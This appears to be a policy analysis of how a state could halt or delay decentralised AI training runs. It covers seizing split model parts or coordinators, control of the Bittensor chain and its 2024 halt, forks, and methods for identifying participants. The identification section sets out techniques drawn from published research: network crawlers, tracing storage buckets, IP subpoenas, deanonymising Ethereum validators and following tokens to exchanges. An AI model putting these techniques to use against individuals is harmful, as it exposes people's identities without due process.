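A collective that splits its model among its peers can lose something that no survivor has. Imagine a model in 32 parts, with three peers holding each part, for a total of 96 peers. Suppose each peer has an independent 10% chance of dropping out before anyone can copy its part. The chance of losing all three copies of a given part is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance of losing at least one of the 32 parts is

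1 − (1 − 0.001)³² ≈ 3%

That risk of accidental loss is tolerable. But a state that knew who held the twelfth part would need to seize only three machines, provided it did so before anyone made another copy. If all 96 peers had held the full model, it would have had to seize them all.

In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues showed that training a model split across peers can cope with ordinary departures. Peers pass work along temporary, randomly chosen chains, which the system rebalances when a peer fails. The researchers trained a model with one billion distinct weights, reused across layers to give it the structure of a 13-billion-parameter model. They used cloud machines that the provider could take back during the run, on connections of less than 200 megabits per second. Rebalancing can send more peers to a part of the model that is short of them, but those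 peers still have to get that part's weights from somewhere.

The usual backup is a checkpoint in outside storage. A new peer loads slightly old weights from it and continues training. However, a store that holds every part of the model gives the state another target and gives anyone with access a full copy.

*All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes CheckFree, a recovery method that needs no backup. When part of the model is lost, a new node replaces it with a weighted average of the two neighbouring parts. The model presumably then has to relearn some of what the lost weights did. The method suits isolated failures, because if a state seized two adjacent parts, neither would have both neighbours left to average.

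Losing updates is much less serious than losing a part's weights. In the BlockTrain protocol, if no updates to a part arrive by the deadline, the old version stays. When Toth and Oprisa simulated a network so poor that no updates arrived, the model learned nothing, but its weights remained available for a later attempt. In their shared test run, two workers trained each part. A state that seized both workers would have destroyed the part only if the coordinator had kept no copy.

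### What the resilience experiments tested

The INTELLECT-1 training run grew from four nodes to 14, though several left or failed along the way. If a node failed during averaging, the software tried again without it. The most serious loss came when four of 12 nodes disappeared at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that a loss of that size can affect the stability of training, and they chose to resume from a checkpoint. The model might have recovered without that step, so the incident shows only that losing a third of the nodes worried the team.

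Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated much heavier losses in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their method, developed at Google, divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. The learners never wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, combines whatever updates have arrived and sends the result back. It can proceed with an update from a single learner.

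The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and carry on. The 5-billion-parameter models averaged 69.8% on a set of language tests when trained with eight learners and 69.7% when trained conventionally. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the team reduced the amount of data in each step to imitate the chip losses of the larger system.

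In a separate test, the team started with four learners and raised the number to as many as 16 for parts of the run, with no clear loss of quality. New machines can therefore join a run of this kind without stopping it, which matters for a state that plans to remove machines one at a time.

The syncer is still a central server, and the simulated failures affected only the learners' chips. The team ran the syncer on ordinary processors that it considered highly stable, which is a reasonable precaution against accidents. If a state seized the syncer, the learners could keep training without it for a while, but their weights would drift apart. A new syncer could then start from one learner's weights.

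All these studies covered accidental or routine losses. In the Google simulation, failures struck at random, and failed chips came back after a delay. A state would seize whatever was hardest to replace, keep it, and look for the replacement too. It might also seize several machines at once, which would be more like INTELLECT-1's loss of four nodes than the isolated failures its software handled automatically. The studies are therefore good evidence that removing scattered peers would achieve little, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of repeatedly seizing a coordinator.

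### Turning an interruption into a lasting stop

If T is the number of days that a run needs without interruptions, n the number of seizures, D the days it takes to recover from each one and W the days of training lost each time, the run takes

T + n(D + W)

days. For Covenant-72B, T was about 90. W would have been at most one round, or 0.015 days, as long as one peer kept the current weights. If each recovery took a day, a state would have needed about 90 successful seizures to double the length of the run. If each took three weeks, four or five would have been enough. Making recovery slower is therefore far more useful to the state than making another raid of the same kind.

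A run can recover quickly only while someone has the weights, the software, control of a validator that the peers will accept, and the skill to combine them. To prevent a quick recovery, a state has to deny at least one of these to everyone who might try to restart the run. The weights are a poor target when two dozen peers have full copies and the developers publish checkpoints, but they may be the best target when the model is split and few peers hold each part. In a full-copy run, it is more promising to keep removing new coordinators before they have done much work, or to prevent the few capable engineers from setting them up.

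Finding a new coordinator may not be difficult in an open run, because it has to make itself known to the peers and the state can enrol as one of them. Seizing it is harder if the organisers have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. The state would need standing arrangements with foreign authorities or hosting companies, because almost a quarter of a run like Covenant-72B could be completed during a legal request that takes three weeks.

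Repeated interruptions could also shrink a collective, as participants tire of waiting and leave. Covenant-72B had about seven more active peers than it used in a typical round, so it could have lost a few without shrinking its rounds. If many more had left, each round would have covered less text, and the run would have taken longer even when the servers were working. It is hard to predict how many would leave, because no state is known to have tried this against a training collective.

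Deterrence by denial depends on whether organisers expect to recover after their servers are seized. If they have already recovered from one seizure in two days, they have good reason to think they can do it again.

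## Who can halt or redirect a blockchain-based AI network?

Putting a collective's coordination on a blockchain gets rid of one server that a state could seize, but somebody still has to run the chain. On Bittensor, which registered and paid Covenant-72B's peers, a few people can stop every transaction at once. Other people, who hold a lot of tokens, can cut a project's pay. Arguments about who "controls" such a network often mix up four powers:

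- Producing blocks. A block producer can leave out one peer's registration. If all the block producers stop, so does the chain.
- Changing the chain's code. Whoever can install new code can change any rule, including the rule about who produces blocks.
- Scoring work. Scoring validators decide which peers earn tokens and sometimes, as with Covenant-72B, which updates go into the model.
- Directing emissions. Bittensor divides its new tokens among its subnets, and a subnet that receives none has nothing to pay its peers with.

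### Blocks and code

Only computers on an approved list can write Bittensor's blocks, an arrangement known as proof of authority. According to *Chain consensus*, in the network's official documentation, a block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the listed computers, counted by voting weight, agree to it. Anyone else can run a copy of the chain and check it, but neither running a copy nor owning tokens gives them a vote.

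Since CVJ.CH's report of March 2026, block production has passed, at least on paper, from Bittensor's original steward, the Opentensor Foundation, to the Rao Foundation. In early October, the *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, a disclosure document from the crypto data company Blockworks, listed the Rao Foundation as the operator of the block-producing computers. The Rao Foundation's only publicly named officer is Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder.

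Changes to the code go through "sudo", an account with authority over the whole chain. Bittensor's *Governance* says that a group called the Triumvirate holds three keys to the account, and that any two are enough to use it. Blockworks identifies the keyholders as Opentensor Foundation employees, but the foundation has not published their names. The keyholders can also replace the approved block producers, so in principle they have more power than the producers do. But an upgrade is a transaction, so the Rao Foundation's computers would have to include it in a block.

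New Bittensor code takes effect only when two key holders approve it, no matter who wrote it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported in April that a new company, Latent 11, had inherited the codebase, while Blockworks credits the Rao Foundation with core development.

Token holders have no vote on any of this. They once had an indirect one, because a Senate of the largest validators had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. CVJ.CH still described that system in March, but according to the official documentation from July, the developers have removed the Senate from the software.

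Bittensor plans to replace these arrangements. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, up to 20 approved people could propose a change, and the Triumvirate would have seven days to pass it. A review group of up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners could then cancel the change if at least 51% voted against it within a day or two. Otherwise it would take effect automatically. The system was not yet running in August. Until the review group's seats are filled, its stage adds no check on the Triumvirate.

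Bittensor plans to choose its block producers by stake. *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, published by TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's community, reported a target of six months when Steeves gave up leadership of the Opentensor Foundation, which Blockworks dates to February 2026. In August the official estimate was roughly another year. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises a June essay in which Steeves wrote that he and a small group of trusted engineers still direct the protocol. TAO Daily supports Bittensor, so it has little reason to invent that admission. Steeves also wrote that he hoped to give up the keys in about eighteen months.

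### Scores and emissions

Stake gives no power over blocks, but it does give power over pay, through the formula that combines the validators' scores. In simplified form, this formula, called Yuma Consensus, is:

W̄ⱼ = the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave peer j or exceeded

Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ)

peer j's share of the peers' pay = Rⱼ / Σ Rₖ

Sᵢ is validator i's stake, Wᵢⱼ is the score it gives peer j, and Rⱼ is the peer's total after the formula caps each score at W̄ⱼ. The cap stops a minority from inflating a friend's pay. But if one validator holds 60% of the stake and gives a peer zero, no score above zero has half the stake behind it. W̄ⱼ is then zero, and the peer earns nothing, however highly everyone else rates it.

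A separate process divides the tokens among subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators set each subnet's share. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, which people buy by staking TAO, Bittensor's main token, in the subnet's pool. More stake brings the subnet more emissions, so anyone with enough TAO can raise a subnet's income by buying its token, or reduce it by selling.

Steeves is one of the few people who could do this on a large scale. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Isn't Going Anywhere* put his public wallet at about 279,000 TAO, the second-largest account on the network. That is nearly 3% of the 9.6 million TAO that CVJ.CH counted in circulation in March. He locked these holdings on 31 May 2026, which limits his ability to sell them.

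### How concentrated was the stake?

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how many wallets it took to reach a majority. They collected daily records for all 64 subnets then active, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, with about 6.7 million entries covering 121,567 wallets. Both work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI network, but their records come from a public blockchain.

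They used two standard measures of concentration. For n wallets, where xᵢ is wallet i's stake, x̄ is the average stake and sᵢ is wallet i's fraction of the total:

Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Herfindahl index = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The Gini coefficient compares the holdings of every pair of wallets. It is 0 if all wallets hold the same amount and close to 1 if one of many wallets holds everything. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the wallets' shares, so large holders dominate it. Four wallets with a quarter each give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce it, here four.

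| Measure, across subnets | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Mean Herfindahl index | 0.138 | 0.062 |
| Median share of the richest 1% of wallets | 90% | 24% |

Stake is distributed very unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.98, but its Herfindahl index is 0.138, below the American antitrust threshold of 0.15 that Lui and Sun cite for an "unconcentrated" market. The measures differ because thousands of nearly empty wallets push the Gini coefficient up and barely affect the Herfindahl index. The Herfindahl index is more informative for a government looking for people to threaten. A value of 0.138 corresponds to about seven equal holders. In subnets more than six months old, the index settled near 0.08, or about twelve equal holders.

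In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held 51% of the stake. That would be under ten wallets in a subnet with 1,000 wallets, and one person can own several. A majority holder can control a subnet's scores and pay, but not its transactions, because the approved computers write Bittensor's blocks regardless of who holds the stake. Lui and Sun's comparison to a 51% attack on Bitcoin, in which a majority can censor or reverse transactions, is therefore misleading. If Bittensor moves to stake-based block production, the distribution of stake across the whole network will also matter for censorship.

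Lui and Sun also found that stake drives rewards more than performance does. They measured this with correlations, where 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Among scoring validators, the correlation with rewards was 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for agreement with other validators. Among peers, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for the trust validators placed in their work.

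The result for validators is mostly by design, because the formula pays them in proportion to stake. The result for peers is more surprising, but it doesn't prove that stake raises their pay, since successful peers may build up stake by leaving their earnings staked.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could presumably evade the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets. The data stop the day before the new emission system began, so they are weak evidence about who holds the stake now.

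### The halt of July 2024

Bittensor's operators have stopped the whole chain in response to a theft. On 22 May 2024, an attacker used leaked credentials to publish a fake version of Bittensor's software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The fake version copied users' keys to a web address that closely resembled the foundation's, according to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an account by Manifold, a company that works on the network. Later that day, the foundation tried to release its own version under the same number and apparently missed the error message.

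The attacker waited until 2 July to use the keys. According to the foundation's timeline in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the attacker began emptying wallets at 19:06 UTC. The foundation noticed the unusual transfers at 19:26, and at 19:41 it stopped all transactions by putting the block producers behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect to them.

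Meanwhile, Manifold and another team had closed a bridge that moved TAO to Ethereum. The attacker had already sent 3,000 TAO across, but another 10,000 got stuck because the attacker didn't know the bridge was closed. In total, the attacker stole about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The chain was still down about 35 hours after its last transaction, while the foundation reviewed its code.

The foundation halted the chain 15 minutes after noticing the problem, without needing a vote or new code. Blockworks describes the Triumvirate as the only body that can pause the chain, but the firewall suggests that whoever runs the block producers can too.

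A similar halt would have disrupted Covenant-72B's payments more than its training. The peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare and had already looked up one another's storage addresses, so they could have kept training unless their software needed new blocks to keep time. New peers could not have registered, and nobody would have received tokens until the chain restarted. Even if all training had stopped, 35 hours would have been 1.6% of a 90-day run.

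### Covenant AI's dispute with Steeves

The April 2026 dispute was about emissions. When Covenant AI announced its departure on 9 April, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending emissions to the company's three subnets. The Block reported further accusations that Steeves had taken away Covenant AI's power to moderate its chat channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to pressure the company. Dare also alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and changed the code whenever he chose.

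Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and their code was destroying nearly all the rewards, and that his sales lowered the subnets' emissions just as anyone else's would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting critical posts, but did not answer the allegation about the Triumvirate.

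Both men may have been describing the same sales. Under the rules in force since 2025, a large holder reduces a subnet's emissions by selling its token, without needing special access to the chain. If someone had used sudo to cut off emissions, the transaction should be visible on the blockchain. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, which sets out both sides' claims and replies, cites no such transaction. It does cite records showing that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO (about $10 million) within hours of his announcement.

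Steeves may be right that he cannot suspend emissions himself, but two of the three key holders could install code that stops a subnet from receiving any. A government that wanted to cut off a subnet this way would need to reach those key holders, or Steeves if Dare is right about his influence.

### What happened to Subnet 3

Subnet 3, where Covenant AI had trained its model, was running again within four days. BlockEden.xyz credits peers with restarting it from open-source code. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* describes Steeves rebuilding it himself under the name Teutonic. The second account seems closer to the truth, since the resulting model's citation lists him as first author. By his own account, Steeves had written the original version of Covenant AI's mechanism, which gave him an advantage most replacements would lack.

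He also rebuilt it without the subnet's owner key, which Dare had kept. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, the matter was still unresolved around the start of May. Validators run the scoring on their own machines, so they could presumably adopt new rules without the owner's consent.

Teutonic now runs a contest between models instead of averaging pseudo-gradients. Each peer downloads the best model so far, trains it alone by any method, and submits the result. Scoring validators compare the two models on the same text. If the challenger is reliably better, it becomes the new "king", and the peer that submitted it collects the subnet's rewards until another model beats it. An outage disrupts this work less, because peers can train for days without hearing from anyone. But each peer must be able to train the whole model on its own equipment, which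 is a serious obstacle to training a very large one.

Steeves nevertheless announced a goal of one trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in the second half of May. The run does not appear to have happened. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported that the subnet finished a 1-billion-parameter model in April and moved on to one with 3.3 billion. Steeves soon announced a 24-billion-parameter model, but the one released in August had 8.6 billion, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

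That model came out of a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August, with 2,163 comparisons and 203 changes of king, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Its reported MMLU score of 75.3% is well above Covenant-72B's 67.1%, but the comparison deserves little weight because nobody has independently reproduced the result, and the developers have not identified the training text or documented any check for leaked test questions. The next model, with about 110 billion parameters, still had only its random starting weights in late August, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

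In response to departures like Covenant AI's, Steeves plans to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens locked in support of it. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reported in April that the locking tool would come first and voting features later. If the system eventually lets token holders replace an owner, a wealthy outsider could take over a subnet by buying and locking enough of its tokens.

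### Could a court order the same people to act?

Bittensor's operators would struggle to persuade a court that they can't halt the chain, because they halted it in 2024. A court with authority over the Rao Foundation could order it to switch off its block producers, and a court with authority over the companies hosting them might be able to get them switched off without the foundation's help. The Triumvirate's members are harder to find, but their employer knows who they are. An order would have to reach at least two of them.

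An intervention could be much narrower than the 2024 halt. The block producers could ignore transactions from one subnet's members, or two key holders could install an upgrade that removes the subnet. Either action would spare the owners of more than 100 other subnets, who might otherwise pressure the foundations to resist.

A court can have upgrade keys used to carry out its orders. In February 2023 England's High Court ordered Oasis, a company whose software managed loans on Ethereum, to help recover cryptocurrency stolen from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. The thief had put some of it into vaults that Oasis's software controlled. Oasis complied by using its upgrade keys, which, like Bittensor's, required several holders to act together. However, Oasis was cooperative, and the order concerned stolen property. To stop a training run, a government would first need a law that made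 the run illegal, and key holders who opposed that law might refuse to comply or move abroad.

### Block producers on Ethereum and Solana

Ethereum shows how compliance works when many people produce the blocks. Most of its block producers buy ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Several builders and relays then left out transactions involving it, although no court had ordered them to. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that participants who intended to comply with the sanctions had made 46% of Ethereum's blocks.

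The banned transactions still went through, because one willing block producer is enough. If a fraction c of blocks comes from producers who refuse a transaction, and each block's producer is chosen at random, the average wait is

1 / (1 − c)

blocks. At 46% the wait is 1.85 blocks instead of one, which fits the average increase of 85% that Wahrstätter and colleagues measured. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so even if 99% refused, the wait would average 20 minutes, roughly one round of Covenant-72B's training. A peer that needs to register only once would hardly notice.

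On Bittensor, one foundation runs all the block producers, so it can stop a transaction from ever going through. Ethereum's block producers could do the same if a large enough majority left the banned transactions out of their own blocks and also rejected other producers' blocks that contained them. The builders who complied with the sanctions did not reject other producers' blocks.

Solana's block producers are a poor target for a state that wants to stop Psyche, whose coordinator is a program on that chain. Solana has hundreds of block producers, and they take very short turns, so nearly all of them would have to refuse the coordinator's transactions. A software fault did stop the whole chain for about five hours in February 2024, until the operators agreed on a restart. But a government that deliberately caused such a failure would disrupt a great deal of unrelated business to delay one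 training run.

The people who run Psyche itself are easier to reach. A Solana program normally has an upgrade key, and whoever holds it can replace the program unless they have given up that power. Someone also has to maintain the list of peers in a permissioned run like Consilience. Nous Research could therefore receive an order much like the one to Oasis, whether or not Solana's block producers agreed with it.

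### Would a fork undo it?

If the foundations obeyed a court order to shut out a training subnet, the subnet's supporters could fork Bittensor. The code is open source and the ledger is public, so they could copy both, appoint new block producers, replace the Triumvirate's keys with their own and start from the last block before the order. Everyone would have the same balance as before, but in a new token.

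Users of Steem, a blockchain for social media, did something similar in 2020. The entrepreneur Justin Sun had bought the company that owned a large share of Steem's tokens. On 2 March he and several exchanges used their stakes, including customers' tokens held by the exchanges, to vote in new block producers. His opponents copied the ledger, left out the company's tokens and launched their own chain, Hive, on 20 March. Hive is still running. The switch took 18 days. If training stopped during a switch of that length, the delay would equal a fifth of a run like Covenant-72B's.

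Training might not have to stop, just as it wouldn't have to if the chain halted. A couple of dozen peers could even do without a fork for a while by keeping a shared list of members and a record of what each was owed.

Making the new token worth something is harder. Exchanges were willing to list Hive, but no government had taken a side in that dispute. Exchanges that operate legally would have good reason to refuse a token created to get around a court order. Without them, a peer paying $50 an hour to rent its machine would have trouble converting its earnings into money for the rent. The peers would also have to trust the people or companies producing the fork's blocks, and if the producers' names became public, the court could send them the same order.

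## Can the participants be identified?

A government that gets no cooperation from the organisers or the block producers might turn to the peers. It can threaten them only if it knows who they are, or at least which company to ask. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware, so the organisers had no list of approved partners to hand over. But each peer had an account on Bittensor and a storage bucket at Cloudflare, and most of them probably rented their machines from a hosting company. An investigator could start from any of these traces:

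| Trace | Who can see it | Who might know the name behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Other peers and, in many networks, anyone who asks | The internet provider or hosting company |
| Storage bucket | Everyone in the run | The storage provider |
| Blockchain account and payments | Everyone | An exchange where the owner bought or sold tokens |
| Rented machine | The hosting company | The hosting company |
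| Name used in chat or on a code-sharing site | Other users | The website, or people who know the user |

### What Bittensor publishes

Bittensor has to publish the account of every registered participant, because the network pays them through a public ledger. Websites called explorers make this ledger readable, and one of them, taostats' *Subnet Metagraph*, has a row for each of the 256 places in Subnet 3. The columns include two account keys: a hotkey, which signs the participant's everyday messages, and a coldkey, which controls its tokens. The "axon" column gives the internet address where the participant accepts connections.

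The address column may not help much in identifying participants. In a 2026 copy of the page, 24 of the first 25 rows had only the placeholder 0.0.0.0. But only three of those 25 participants were earning anything, so they are a poor guide to what active peers publish. Peers that exchange updates through storage buckets don't need to accept connections from strangers, so they would have little reason to publish an address.

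The bucket is a better lead because its web address on Cloudflare R2 normally contains the customer's account identifier, and Cloudflare presumably has the customer's email address, billing details and some record of the connections that uploaded files. An investigator who had joined Covenant-72B's run could have listed all the buckets and sought leads on every peer with a single order to Cloudflare, an American company.

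A bucket is also good evidence of what its owner did, because anyone with the read key can download a pseudo-gradient and test it the way the scoring validator does. Registration is much weaker evidence, since most of the accounts in those 25 rows appear to have been idle.

### How a crawler maps a network

Peers that connect to one another directly reveal their internet addresses, and an investigator can collect these with a program called a crawler. Kiffer, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins*, ran crawlers on public blockchain networks for nine months. The details differed between networks, but the usual procedure was:

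1. Start with a few known addresses, such as those built into the network's software.
2. Ask each of those computers for the addresses of others it knows.
3. Add every new address to a queue and ask the same question there.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.
5. Try to connect to each address to see whether anything answers.

The last step can greatly change the result. On a median day, the researchers collected 257,019 Bitcoin addresses, but only 11,309 (4%) answered. On Polkadot, another blockchain, 9,151 of 9,386 addresses answered. Counting every Bitcoin address would have overestimated the number of reachable computers by a factor of more than 20.

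Crawlers also miss participants. Most home routers use network address translation (NAT), which lets several devices share one public address and usually blocks incoming connections that none of them requested. A computer behind such a router can take part in a network without answering a crawler. Earlier studies that Kiffer and colleagues cite estimated that Bitcoin had about twice as many unreachable computers as reachable ones. If that is right, a crawl finds only about a third of the network.

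Studies of IPFS, a network in which people's computers store and serve files, had the same problem. The crawler in *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) started from six default computers and mapped the network more than 9,500 times. *Mapping the Interplanetary Filesystem* (2020) crawled it for about a week and found that 52% of nodes gave only local addresses, which outsiders can't use because they work only inside one home or office network. According to *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), a series of earlier crawls found 44,000 nodes on average, of which only a fraction were reachable. Crawlers can't see IPFS's client nodes because these don't appear in the shared directory.

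Hivemind's peers keep a similar directory, so a crawler should be able to find those that accept connections. An investigator would probably learn more by running an ordinary peer, because even a volunteer behind a home router has to contact other peers to exchange updates, and might eventually contact the investigator's. In a collective with a few dozen peers, the investigator's peer might soon exchange updates with all the others.

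Crawling Bittensor's blockchain would find the computers that keep copies of the ledger, but it could miss training peers, which can send their transactions through someone else's copy. Kiffer and colleagues did not measure Bittensor individually, and Lui and Sun studied its wallets and rewards, not its internet addresses. Neither study gives a figure for how many of its training peers an investigator could locate.

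A crawler works only on a network that advertises itself. Internet providers could look for an unannounced run by monitoring traffic, but Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, rates this "very low" in effectiveness against both states and non-state developers.

### What one computer learned about BitTorrent

The largest demonstration of this kind of monitoring comes from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users download pieces of a file from one another. Servers called trackers give each new user the addresses of those sharing a given file. In *Spying the World from your Laptop*, Le Blond, Legout and colleagues (2010) used a single machine to query The Pirate Bay's trackers, then the largest, for 103 days in 2009.

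Once a day, the researchers' program asked the trackers to list every file. Every two hours, it spent about 30 minutes going through 500,000 to 750,000 files, requesting addresses until it had those of at least 90% of the users sharing each one. By the end, the researchers had collected 148 million addresses. Covenant-72B had far fewer peers than that, so the size of today's training collectives is no obstacle to monitoring them.

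Le Blond and colleagues also tried to identify who first uploaded each file, using two methods. In the first, they contacted the tracker as soon as a website announced a new file. If only one other user was there, that user had to be the uploader. In the second, they took a public username that had announced at least ten files, found the address sharing the most of those files, and assumed it belonged to the person using that name.

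Together, the two methods identified an address for 70% of 39,298 new files. Both methods gave an address for 9,243 of the files, and the addresses matched in 99.99% of those cases. The researchers had no list of the true uploaders to check against, but the two methods use different evidence and would rarely make the same mistake.

The second method suggests how an investigator could connect a name in a training collective's chat channel to an account on the blockchain. Suppose a user complains three times over several weeks that their machine has just crashed, and each time the same account stops submitting updates. If there are 24 active peers and each has a 5% chance of stopping in any given hour, the expected number of innocent peers that match by coincidence is

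23 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2 after one complaint

23 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.003 after three

One match therefore means little, but three would be strong evidence unless the crashes had a common cause, such as a faulty software update. The chat name may still be a pseudonym, but people often use the same one for years on several websites, and one of those sites may have their real name.

### Locating Ethereum's block producers

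A network can also reveal its participants when its messages don't include their addresses. Ethereum's block producers, called validators, number more than a million because one computer can run thousands of them. Each validator votes on new blocks about once every six minutes, and its votes include its ID but not its location. Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, worked out the locations from how votes travel through the network.

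To save bandwidth, Ethereum spreads the votes over 64 channels. By default, a computer relays the votes on only two of them, but it sends out its own validators' votes on whichever channel each vote belongs to. If a computer passes on a vote from one of the other 62 channels, it probably produced that vote itself. One such vote could be an accident, so the researchers looked for a pattern. For a computer that relays n channels, they attributed a validator to it only if the fraction of that validator's votes arriving from outside those channels exceeded

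0.9 × (64 − n) / 64

which is about 87% when n is two. They also required enough votes for the pattern to be reliable.

Heimbach and colleagues used four listening computers to locate 161,057 validators, more than 15% of the total, in three days. Each computer cost about $100 a day to run. The researchers had no independent record of the true locations, so they relied on consistency checks. In 794 cases, more than one of their computers had examined the same machine, and 96% of the time those computers found exactly the same validators on it.

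Their first count was much higher, at about 253,000 validators. They excluded about 92,000 of these, more than a third, because 17 machines seemed to belong to relay services, which pass on votes for many unrelated customers. One of those machines had appeared to host 84,165 validators. Without that check, an investigator would have attributed the excluded validators to relay operators who probably didn't run them.

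A training collective could try to hide its peers in the same way, by having them forward one another's updates. An observer could apply a similar analysis, and a long run would provide plenty of data. The analysis would be harder if every peer relayed everything, just as Heimbach and colleagues' method fails on a computer that relays all 64 channels. But that would use a lot of bandwidth, because even a compressed pseudo-gradient is far larger than a vote on Ethereum.

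### From an address to a person

To identify a participant from an IP address, an investigator records the address, the port number (which distinguishes connections that share an address) and the exact time. A public register shows which company holds the address, and a court can order that company to provide its customer records. Copyright holders have used this method for years. As Infosecurity Magazine's *BitTorrent monitoring discovers file-sharers within 3 hours* explains, they subpoena the internet provider for a user's physical address and then send a letter, often demanding payment.

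*The Unbearable Lightness of Monitoring*, a University of Birmingham study by Chothia, Cova and colleagues, measured 1,033 groups of file-sharers over 36 days spread across two years. It distinguishes indirect monitoring, which relies on clues such as an address appearing in a tracker's list, from direct monitoring, which connects to the user and checks whether they are sharing the file. An investigator of a training collective should prefer direct monitoring, because a list can contain addresses that are out of date or that somebody else put there.

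Even a correct address may be shared by hundreds of people. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind of internet address, have run short, so many providers put large numbers of customers behind one address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured this sharing with traffic records from a large content delivery network, which delivers web pages for other companies. One person's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many people rises by day and falls by night in a smooth curve. The researchers looked for that curve in each address's hourly traffic. In their tests, they could detect it reliably once about 75 subscribers shared an address.

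Depending on the country, 1–3% of active IPv4 addresses were shared on this scale, but they produced 25–54% of IPv4 traffic. Their share of traffic rose steadily between January 2024 and October 2025. The provider can pick out one customer if it has logged which port each customer was using at the time. If it hasn't, an investigator looking for one volunteer could be left with hundreds of households. Blocking the address would cut off all of those households.

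Hsu and colleagues found that cloud companies accounted for 14% of the traffic from shared addresses, largely because of proxy services, which forward their customers' connections. Virtual private networks (VPNs) also forward connections, so the investigator sees the VPN company's address and has to ask that company who was using it. The company may be abroad or may have kept no records. A VPN costs a few dollars a month, so any volunteer worried about being found can afford one.

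### Rented machines

Many of the addresses in these networks lead to data centres rather than homes. Kiffer and colleagues found 96% of Solana's visible computers at hosting companies. Heimbach and colleagues found that cloud services ran about half of the Ethereum machines they identified, and that those machines held around 90% of the validators. A training peer with eight B200 processors is even less likely to be in someone's house, because that server can draw about 14 kilowatts.

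A hosting company is generally a better source for identifying a participant than a home internet provider. It knows who rented the machine and how they paid, and it can also switch the machine off. But the machine's location is weak evidence of where the customer is. Half of BitTorrent's top 20 uploaders in 2009 used servers at a French or a German hosting company. Of the 1,515 files that came from the French company's servers, 552 had "spanish" in their names and only 13 had the tag for French. Le Blond and colleagues concluded that the uploaders were unlikely to be French. A state that classified participants by server location could similarly mistake its own citizens for foreigners, or foreigners for its own citizens.

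Some customers rent through a marketplace that resells access to other companies' machines. The data centre operator then knows only the reseller, so the investigator needs a second order for the reseller, possibly in a second country. If the customer gave the reseller a false name and paid in cryptocurrency, the investigator would next try to trace the payment.

### Following the tokens

Anyone can follow a peer's earnings across Bittensor's ledger from one account to the next. This trail usually becomes useful for identifying the peer when it reaches an exchange. Exchanges commonly give each customer a separate deposit address, and those that obey anti-money-laundering laws check customers' identity documents. If a peer sends its earnings to such an address, a court can order the exchange to name the customer.

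Investigators may also be able to identify a participant from how they first acquired tokens. A new peer normally needs some TAO to register, and someone who avoids cashing out may still have bought their first tokens with a bank card. The ledger keeps that transaction permanently, so an investigator can look for it years after the run has finished. Internet providers and VPN companies, by contrast, may delete their logs within months. Explorer websites can also stop publishing their lists of addresses, as one Ethereum explorer and one Solana explorer that Kiffer and colleagues had used did in 2025.

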